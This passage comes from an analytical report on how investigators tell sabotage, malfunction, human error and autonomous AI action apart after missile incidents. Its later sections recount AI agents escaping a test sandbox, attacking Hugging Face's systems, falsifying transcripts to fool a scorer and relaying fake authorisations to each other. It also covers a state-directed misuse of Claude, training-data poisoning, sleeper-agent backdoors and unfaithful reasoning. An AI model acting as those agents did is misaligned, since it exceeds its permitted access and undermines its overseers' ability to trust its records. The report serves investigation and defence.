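Investigators suspected a circuit board. The stronger evidence for a fault was that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s, according to *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010). A known weakness makes another accident more likely, though it would also help a saboteur disguise sabotage as a fault.

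Even with the suspect part identified, Thomas did not commit to a cause. "It could be the part, it could be the way that it was installed," he said in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2010), adding that the way the system queried it might also be responsible. Teams from two bases were trying to reproduce the failure. Reproducing it would have shown that a fault could produce these symptoms, but not that one had done so that morning. Nor would being unable to reproduce it have proved sabotage, since NORAD never managed to reproduce its false alarm of November 1979 exactly.

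Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in the New York Times in 2017 that someone had installed a circuit card improperly. If he was right, an incident that the Air Force first described as an equipment failure began with a human error, and the card itself may not have been faulty.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and nobody died. Although India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, the incident is the closest real comparison to an accidental nuclear launch, because one nuclear-armed state had to work out why another had just fired a missile into its territory.

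| Date (2022) | What happened | What each side could know |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time | Pakistani air defence detects a fast object over northern India | Pakistan knows its speed and course. India's crew knows that a missile has left without an order from above |
| 9 March, about 6:50 p.m. | The missile lands near Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan | Pakistan has the wreckage. India has the launcher, the crew and the records |
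| 10 March | Pakistan's military spokesman describes the flight in public and asks India to explain | Pakistan can name the type of weapon in general terms but not the cause |
| 11 March | India's defence ministry expresses regret and blames a technical malfunction during routine maintenance | Pakistan has only India's word. India has ordered an inquiry but not completed it |
| 12 March | Pakistan rejects an internal Indian inquiry and demands a joint one | No change |
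| 15 March | India's defence minister tells parliament that the release was accidental and that the missile system is safe | No change |
| 23 August | The Indian Air Force announces that three officers departed from standard procedures, and that the government has dismissed them | India has its official finding. Pakistan still can't check it |

Pakistan's radar showed where the missile came from and that it had turned towards Pakistan in flight. Such a turn could result from a programmed route, a guidance fault or a deliberate choice of target. Only after the missile landed did Pakistan learn from the wreckage that it carried no live warhead, which counted against an attack. During the seven-minute flight, Pakistan could have judged India's intentions only by the circumstances: a single missile, no wider attack and no crisis. Petrov had reasoned in much the same way in 1983.

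Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Pakistan hasn't confirmed this. Its public response was to summon India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and send a list of questions. It asked why India hadn't informed it immediately, whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance, and whether the armed forces had really been handling this one or "some rogue elements". The last question was about an unauthorised launch, which neither the radar track nor the wreckage could rule out.

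The difference between India's two explanations matters because, if someone breached procedure, the equipment may have worked exactly as intended. The first explanation came within two days, before the inquiry could have established much, so it was at best preliminary. The officers at the launcher would have known what they had done far sooner than the ministry, but they also had the most reason to keep quiet about it.

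The later explanation is better supported but still disputed. The Air Force told the Delhi High Court, in papers that the Indian press reported in 2024, that the crew knew the missiles were still connected to the launcher's electrical system and failed to stop an unsafe act. One of the dismissed officers is contesting his dismissal and argues that he was trained only in maintenance. If so, whoever assigned him to the post is partly at fault.

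Either explanation was also embarrassing for India. Six weeks before the accident, it had signed its first contract to export the BrahMos, to the Philippines, so blaming the hardware was bad for sales. Blaming the officers raised doubts about how India controls its forces. Outsiders can't conclude much from a government giving an embarrassing explanation if the alternative would have embarrassed it too.

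### The centrifuges at Natanz

Investigators may mistake sabotage for a series of ordinary faults. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility, but journalists and most outside analysts attribute it to them.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter atoms. Iran's early model often broke down even when nobody interfered with it, so engineers expected to replace some regularly. When more than usual failed, a bad batch of parts, poor assembly or careless operators could each explain it. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2010 that about 1,000 machines might have been lost in late 2009 or early 2010.

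The program made the diagnosis much harder by showing the operators recordings of normal operation while it interfered with the machines. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analysed the code, described this in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). An engineer who trusted the display would have concluded that the control system was healthy and looked for the fault in the centrifuges.

American officials told David Sanger of the New York Times in 2012 that the attacks were meant to make the Iranians blame their own parts, engineers or competence, and that no two were exactly alike. They also said that Iran dismissed some of its staff. According to Sanger, the plant's managers eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people inside to watch the machines and report by radio what they saw. This was sensible, because a person standing beside a centrifuge doesn't depend on the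 control room's display.

The cause came to light only because the program had spread to computers outside the plant. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found the program while investigating an Iranian customer's computers, which kept restarting. Researchers in several countries spent months working out what it was for. In November, Iran's president acknowledged that software had damaged a limited number of centrifuges. By then, Iran had been replacing the broken machines for a year or more.

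Stuxnet proved that saboteurs can fake normal readings, but it differs from an attack on a launch system in two ways. Its makers wanted slow damage that looked like bad luck, whereas someone trying to provoke a launch would need one dramatic event. The Natanz operators also depended heavily on one control system, while a nuclear command post has several sources of information.

### North Korea's failed missiles

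North Korea test-fired its Musudan missile eight times in 2016, by the usual count, and seven of the tests failed. Some missiles exploded soon after ignition. In March 2017, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many readers concluded that the United States had caused the failures.

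The article didn't establish this. It quoted supporters who believed the attacks were working, but also experts who thought manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders or incompetence could explain the results. Jeffrey Lewis, a North Korean weapons specialist, argued soon afterwards that the sabotage story was weak, partly because other North Korean missiles were flying successfully in the same period. Most analysts think the Musudan was based on a demanding Soviet submarine missile that North Korea had hardly flown before 2016, and new, difficult designs often fail repeatedly.

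The Musudan's seven failures in eight tests are only weak evidence that it was sabotaged rather than badly designed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a badly designed missile fails 70% of the time and a sabotaged one 90% of the time. The chance of exactly seven failures in eight tests is then about 20% for the badly designed missile and 38% for the sabotaged one. The test record therefore roughly doubles the odds of sabotage relative to bad design, so someone who started at ten to one against sabotage should now be at about five to one against. The record does rule out a mature missile that fails one time in ten, but nobody claimed that the Musudan was mature.

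In 2017 North Korea switched to missiles with a different engine and soon launched several successfully. This is consistent with both a design flaw that the new engine avoided and sabotage that was aimed at the old missile and might not have worked on the new one.

The United States and North Korea each had only part of the evidence, so even the supposed saboteur might be unable to say what had caused a failure. Washington knew what sabotage it had attempted, if any, but couldn't easily tell whether it had caused a particular explosion. Pyongyang had the factory records and any data the missiles had transmitted in flight, but didn't know what Washington had attempted.

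### What separates the explanations

These cases suggest six tests that an investigator could apply to a launch, a false warning or a loss of contact. Each test can fail in a known way.

| Test | A case where it helps | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Do all the failed parts share one point? | 1961: the duplicate lines met in one place | The bombed towers of May 1961: saboteurs also attack points that many lines depend on |
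| Does the failure coincide with something else? | 1967: the interference matched the solar bursts | North Korea: the failures followed a reported order to sabotage, which doesn't show that the order caused them |
| Does it recur after someone replaces the parts? | Natanz: new centrifuges kept breaking | North Korea: new missiles also kept failing, but they shared a difficult design |
| Do the instruments look normal while something is plainly wrong? | Natanz: operators saw recordings of normal operation | June 1980: NORAD's own screen looked normal because a faulty chip affected only the messages to other posts |
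| Has anyone left traces of entry? | Natanz: researchers found the program itself | 2010: a clean inspection of the silos couldn't exclude an intruder on the network |
| Does a witness who doesn't rely on the suspect system agree? | 1961: the bomber near Thule, if Phillips's account is right | BrahMos: Pakistan's radar tracked the missile correctly but couldn't show why it had been fired |

Some of these tests are much harder to defeat than others. A saboteur who controls a display can make it look normal, and one who controls a log can delete traces or plant false ones that implicate someone else. To defeat an independent check, the saboteur would have to reach a second system at the same time, possibly one they don't know about. What an engineer sees in person, or hears in a radio call to an aircraft, is therefore more valuable than another reading from the same network.

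None of the six tests reliably separates human error from malfunction. To do that, an investigator has to find out what instructions the equipment received and whether it responded to them as designed. If it did, the investigator has to find out who supplied the instructions, and interviews and records of who was present may be more useful than another examination of the hardware. The source could be a careless officer or an intruder. At Natanz, the centrifuges were following commands from a control system that an enemy had altered.

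Saboteurs who use AI could make several of the tests less reliable. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, expect machine learning to help an intruder's traffic blend in with a network's normal activity, which would leave fewer noticeable traces of entry. They also describe a state that tries to become a supplier of components for its adversary's military systems. Replacing a suspect part is a poor test if the replacement comes from the same compromised supplier. Avin and Amadae present these threats as cheaper and larger versions of existing ones, and their scenarios are illustrations that aren't based on measurements.

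The tests also take very different amounts of time. A call to an independent witness can take minutes, and so can a check for a shared point of failure if someone has already mapped where the lines run. In 1961 nobody at SAC seems to have had such a map. The silo inspections of 2010 took hours, the Indian inquiry took more than five months, and Iran needed a year or longer. A leader who believed a missile was on its way would probably have results from only the two fastest tests when deciding how to respond.

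## Telling an AI acting on its own from one that people directed or tampered with

If investigators have ruled out a broken part and a careless operator, and an AI agent took the last step before a launch, they still have to find out whether the agent acted on its own, followed someone's orders, or did what a saboteur had trained or tricked it into doing. No launch has raised this question, but AI agents have broken into real computer systems both with and without human orders. In the best-documented case without orders, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Once OpenAI's security staff were looking at the right agents, they took about a day to connect them to the attack. Explaining why the agents did it took another five weeks, and parts of the explanation are still uncertain.

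### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents took over parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got online and set up a shared message board.

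METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Each company had part of the evidence.

| Date (2026) | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
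|---|---|---|
| Late May | Nothing | One team has seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Nothing | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service, but their leaders don't grasp the importance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Something has broken in | Nothing about Hugging Face |
| 16 July | An AI agent system did it, but whose is unknown | What Hugging Face has announced |
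| 17 July | No change | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | No change | An alert leads to the ExploitGym agents, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI has found some of the stolen credentials | Its own agents were probably responsible |

A routine request from OpenAI to Hugging Face revealed that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite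 detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for help with a clean-up that Hugging Face had already done.

Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation. For instance, anyone could have used the outside account, because its credentials were exposed on the internet. But finding all three in records that two companies had kept separately is very hard to explain unless both were looking at the same intruder.

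Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days, using some of the agent's logs recovered from an outside server that it had used as a base. The company then compared these actions with its own platform's logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting timeline. Hugging Face had far more evidence than the target of a missile would have, but that evidence still didn't show where the agent had come from. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to someone using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable model without any. Either way, somebody would have chosen the model for the attack. The disclosure doesn't mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

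Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. In that case, the two companies might not have had a good enough relationship to compare credentials over a weekend and a Monday, and the server name in Hugging Face's records would have looked like proof of a state attack.

### Whether anyone ordered the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed." The main evidence is the agents' instructions. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR reports that they were told to solve each task through one specified software flaw and that any other approach would count as a failure.

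An outsider might still have joined the message board and given orders there. METR took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in its set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. METR did this to check that its data were complete, but the result also makes a hidden human participant less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because if a person had written one message in every 1,000, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Nothing in the published findings suggests that there was such a person.

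But the agents did take orders from one another. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with that agent. In another episode, an agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote that authorisation had arrived and carried on. An investigator who read only the first agent's log could easily think a human had given the approval. Investigators therefore have to trace every instruction back to the person or agent that first gave it.

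The case is only a partial model for an AI-initiated launch. The agents chose the victim, but OpenAI had asked them to attack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block such work, so that it could measure their capabilities. An agent in a command system would presumably have a more defensive task and more restrictions.

### What the agents wanted

The first explanation of the motive turned out to be incomplete. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had been trying to get the test's solutions, and Hugging Face inferred the same thing. This was a sensible conclusion, because the only customer content the intruder had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test.

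METR concluded a month later that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had been given tasks that couldn't be done in the permitted way. They had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check their methods. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. They could have submitted their answers on the first night.

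OpenAI's August account still lists looking for solutions online as a main cause, and also describes the mistaken belief about the scorer. The two investigations differ mostly in emphasis. Both found that the impossible tasks mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

After an unexplained launch, a target government would want to know whether more missiles were coming. Inferring this from the choice of target would be tempting but could mislead it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim saw exactly what its intruder had taken and still got the main reason wrong. The intruder's motive rested on a false belief about a scoring program, which no outsider could have guessed.

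### What the investigators could not settle

Some of the records were unreliable because the agents had worked on falsifying them, hoping to fool the scorer by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but METR noted that it might have missed more skilful tampering. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs METR found in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless OpenAI was referring to a separate set of logs. The software under investigation had tampered with its own record, much as a saboteur faked the normal readings at Natanz, but no saboteur was involved here.

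The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computer cluster that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, partly because they had little reason to, but can't rule it out.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. For this reason, another company's model would have been a better choice, though it might have refused the work. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its own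 analysis, but their safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, and could remove confidential information from the published text. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges it was aware that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR still doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

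### When people direct the AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign in which it estimated that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few.

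The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing its clients' defences. Claude was therefore following instructions but was misinformed about their purpose, and nobody had altered the model.

The two cases would look much alike to the victims. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists signs of an AI-driven attack such as many actions in parallel, repeated actions and invented details in the logs. Claude invented details in the 2025 campaign, when it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Such signs can help establish that software carried out an attack, but not whether a person was giving it orders. The share of the work that the AI did doesn't settle that either, because an agent could do 90% of the work and still be acting on a spy's orders.

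Only the AI companies had the records that distinguished the two cases. Anthropic could see the accounts, the false cover story and the moments when a person gave approval. OpenAI could see that it had started the test itself and had not mentioned Hugging Face in the instructions. Several outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check its conclusions, a problem that would be much more serious if the case involved a missile.

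### Twelve weeks before the victim heard

A third case shows how long whoever holds the evidence can take to share it. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and the two companies' records matched. In the Medicare case, the news had to come from OpenAI, and Australia is a friendly country with no reason to suspect the company of wanting to harm it. The target of an accidental launch would be waiting for such news from an adversary.

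### How sure an investigator can be

A 2018 guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out three levels of confidence for intelligence judgments about who carried out a cyberattack. High confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for anything else. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps. Analysts look at the attacker's habits, the computers and accounts used, the malicious software, and the likely intent.

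A single attack can deserve a different level for each part of the conclusion. In the Hugging Face case:

- That OpenAI's agents carried out the attack deserves high confidence. Two companies' records match, and the security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired, helped to validate the findings.
- That no person ordered it deserves nearly as much, though here outsiders depend more heavily on what OpenAI chose to provide.
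- The motive deserves moderate confidence at most, because the first account needed revision and the later one rests largely on the agents' own written reasoning.

Saboteurs can also forge the usual clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its code contained a marker that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had copied the marker in, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A saboteur who wanted to blame a government's AI could similarly run another copy of the same model, which would act in the same style. Evidence that the model was involved would therefore not show that the government's own copy had acted by itself.

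### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Someone could also tamper with the model before anyone used it. A language model learns from large amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents there that teach the model unwanted behavior. The most troublesome kind creates a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, date or pattern appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wanted.

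In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to tamper with models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

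Nobody has shown that 250 documents could make an agent attempt a launch. Writing gibberish is much simpler than choosing a harmful action at the right moment, and today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. But the experiment does show that a large training set is poor protection against poisoning. A military's model would be harder to poison if the military vetted all the training text itself, but a military that adapted a commercial model would inherit whatever that model had already learned.

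*Sleeper Agents*, an earlier Anthropic paper published in January 2024, tested whether later training removes a trigger. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Training that tried to provoke the bad behaviour and correct it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to find. A model with a hidden trigger could therefore pass its approval tests without faking its behaviour, as long as the testers didn't think to include the trigger.

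Investigators can't rule out a hidden trigger by testing alone, because the best-hidden ones may be impossible to detect that way. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in a classifier and that no feasible amount of testing the classifier's answers would reveal it. There is no public case of anyone using such a backdoor.

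A model can pick up a bad habit in training without anyone sabotaging it. OpenAI found that the main model in the Hugging Face attack had trained during the weeks when other agents were already leaving notes and getting online. Training had rewarded some of its successful cheating, and cheating became more common as training continued. Nobody had designed the training environment to teach the model these habits. Investigators who trace an act to training therefore still have to ask whether someone trained the behavior in deliberately.

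### The investigation in order

Four questions, taken in this order, narrow down the possibilities. Each is worth asking only if someone saved the necessary records beforehand.

| Question | What "yes" implies | What "no" implies |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person instruct the AI to do it? | The AI was that person's instrument | The AI's own choice, tampering and a fault all remain possible |
| Does the running model match the approved copy? | Nobody changed the model after approval, though someone may have poisoned it earlier | Someone altered or replaced it, or staff updated it without recording the change |
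| Do the same inputs reproduce the act? | The model and its inputs are enough to explain what happened | Some inputs are missing, the act is rare, or something other than the model did it |
| Does the act persist without a suspect input? | The cause is in the model or in some other input | The input mattered, whether as a planted trigger, a false report or an ordinary circumstance |

Investigators check the AI's instructions first, because a genuine human order would settle whether the AI acted on its own. They have to confirm that the named person really sent the order, since operators can lie about who they are, as GTG-1002's did. They also have to check for instructions that arrived inside documents, web pages or sensor messages. A sentence hidden in a data file can redirect an agent that reads it, and whoever wrote it would then be directing the AI.

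**Model comparison.** Engineers can check whether a model has been altered by comparing a short digital fingerprint of its file with the original's. The fingerprint changes if even one of the model's billions of numbers does. It has to come from the copy that was running when the act took place, because the stored file may be intact even if the copy in memory was altered. Engineers also can't rely on a file's name. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents stored their own software package under the name of a trusted one, although OpenAI found no sign that any other test had run it.

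The comparison must also cover the standing instructions and software around the model. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower when it ran with the public product's instructions and software. Two copies of a model with the same fingerprint can therefore behave very differently. If the model matches but its standing instructions don't, investigators should find out who changed them.

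The next step is to replay the saved inputs to the approved model, in isolation, and see whether it does the same thing. One attempt is not enough, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how computers group their calculations can change the result. In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

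Investigators need many replays to detect a rare act. Suppose again that an untampered model attempts a launch in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Three hundred replays would most likely contain no attempt, and investigators might wrongly conclude that an intruder must have sent the command. With 3,000 replays, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. The July agents also show why a rate is more useful than a single result. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, but some refused, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical."

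A replay may also fail because the original conditions no longer exist. The July agents influenced one another through thousands of messages and acted on live systems that Hugging Face has since repaired. OpenAI had also blocked access to the main model to contain it. That was the safest response to a dangerous model, but it removed one of the best ways to find out what was wrong with it. METR couldn't query the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

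If the act recurs, investigators can remove one input at a time. If the model attempts a launch when a sensor message contains an odd phrase, and stops when the phrase is removed, the phrase may be a planted trigger. But ordinary circumstances can have an equally large effect. In the King's College London war games, GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear weapons far more often when there was a deadline, and nobody had tampered with it. Investigators can also give the phrase to a similar model trained on different data. A planted trigger should affect only the model whose training data was poisoned, while a deadline would probably affect both.

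OpenAI accidentally ran a rough version of this test in early July, when it rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped the message board. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages and set up another board. The habit persisted without the old messages, which suggests that it came from the model and its situation. This fits what OpenAI later found in the training records.

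Investigators would have the strongest case that an AI initiated a launch by its own choice if there was no human order, the model matched its approved copy, and the act recurred in replays whichever suspicious input they removed. The main remaining alternative would be a trigger planted before approval and hidden in an input that nobody suspected. To check for such a trigger, they would have to examine where the training data came from, which is slow and might be impossible for a model bought from a company.

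### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, called a chain of thought, may not show an investigator what actually determined its decision. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and picking out the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

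In the July transcripts, the agents were very open about what they were doing. They wrote that they were attacking a third party, that this was probably unauthorised, and that they meant to deceive the scorer. METR's account of their motive depends heavily on these passages. But METR also noticed that the agents seemed to assume the scorer would see only their actions, not their reasoning. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might be less frank. The agents' reasoning was also wrong about how the scorer worked, even though it was sincere as far as anyone can tell.

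A poisoned model's written reasoning could mislead investigators, because the model could be trained to give a plausible military justification whenever the trigger appeared. It would then look as if the AI had thought the matter over and chosen to fire. Stated reasons are best treated as leads to check against what the model did. For example, METR could give some weight to the agents' talk of fooling the scorer because much of the work the agents assigned one another had that purpose.

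### Days and weeks against 30 minutes

OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began, whereas an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. The quickest step, from the alert on 19 July to making that link on 20 July, still took about a day. The reports that explained the agents' behaviour came 46 days after the attack began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry, including into how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

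Some of this time was avoidable. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it thought would normally have taken days. OpenAI had software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now expects staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An intercontinental missile's flight also takes about 30 minutes, but nobody can pause it while they investigate.

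A launching state that had prepared well might get through the first two questions in the time available. It could quickly check whether a valid order existed, and comparing fingerprints takes minutes if the approved one is already on file. It might also have time to run thousands of replays if the decision was short, the inputs had been saved and a spare copy of the model was ready to run. It would not have time to trace a poisoned document through the training data, however well it had prepared.

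The target country could not inspect the model, so it would have no quick way to tell whether a report that an AI had fired the missile was true or an excuse prepared for a deliberate strike.

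## Deciding what to do before the cause is known

A government under attack has to choose a response even if it can't yet tell whether the cause was an enemy, an accident or an AI. RAND tested how policy specialists would make that choice in an exercise about a cyberattack that turned out to come from a group of AI agents.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of the exercise, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns:

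1. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later in the game, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

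In the first turn, the participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What it would require from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Nothing, since China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition, if possible |
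| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads | Rapid, close cooperation |

The participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. They also favoured more aggressive action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

They then looked for steps that would be right whatever the cause, which the exercise called "no-regret" responses. They chose three:

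- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

They also wanted a quick way to tell whether an AI's attack was accidental or intentional. In all four runs, they said it would help to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis. One group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate.

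Each run had 11 to 14 participants, 50 in total. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the third run consisted mostly of junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and Smith and colleagues don't say how many people favoured each option. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of what a real government would choose, though it is good evidence of which choices would conflict.

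The comparison with a nuclear attack is also limited. A week of game time passed between the attack and the explanation, and the participants then learned the cause for certain. A leader facing a missile would have minutes to decide, would probably still be unsure of the cause afterwards, and could not take back a nuclear strike. But the leader would face the same dilemma, because the best response to an enemy attack is among the worst responses to an accident.

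### Responses to a single missile

Suppose a country's satellites and radars both indicate that one missile is coming from a rival's territory. Its leader could retaliate immediately, protect the country's forces and wait, or treat the launch as an accident and work with the rival.

| Actual cause | Retaliate immediately | Protect forces and wait | Treat it as an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Uses weapons that a second wave might destroy | Loses some of those weapons, but the rest can still retaliate | Gives the attacker time, and perhaps a reason to try again |
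| False alarm | Starts a nuclear war over nothing | The alarm ends when nothing lands | Causes confusion but little harm |
| Malfunction or human error | Turns one disaster into a war | Gives the rival time to explain | Both sides can work to prevent another launch |
| Unauthorised launch | Punishes a government that didn't order it | Gives that government time to regain control | Helps, unless the rebels hold more missiles |
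| Sabotage by a third party | Gives the saboteur the war it wanted | Gives both sides time to compare evidence | Both sides can look for the saboteur |
| AI-initiated launch | May kill the people trying to shut the AI down | Gives them time, though the AI may fire again | The two sides can share what they know about the AI |

A launch caused by a broken switch is probably a single event, but an AI that has fired one missile may be able to fire others. The target country would then have a real reason to destroy the remaining missiles before the AI used them. Yet the other country's government might still control its submarines, and it would see an attack on its silos as the start of a war. Destroying the silos would make sense only if that government agreed to it or had clearly lost control of everything else.

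Some of RAND's no-regret steps also apply to a nuclear crisis. A government could move its leaders to safety, save its sensor data, disconnect suspect software and contact the rival. Other steps that seem defensive are riskier. Getting bombers into the air protects them from a strike on their bases, but a rival that has just lost control of a missile might mistake this for the start of an attack. Even disconnecting software could be a mistake if the sensors or communications depended on it.

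### How confident a leader would need to be

A simple calculation shows when immediate retaliation would make sense. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is deliberate, *W* the harm from retaliating against a country that didn't mean to attack, and *D* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is deliberate.

If the leader retaliates immediately, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the leader waits, it is *p* × *D*. Retaliating immediately is better only if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

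*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *W* ÷ *D*

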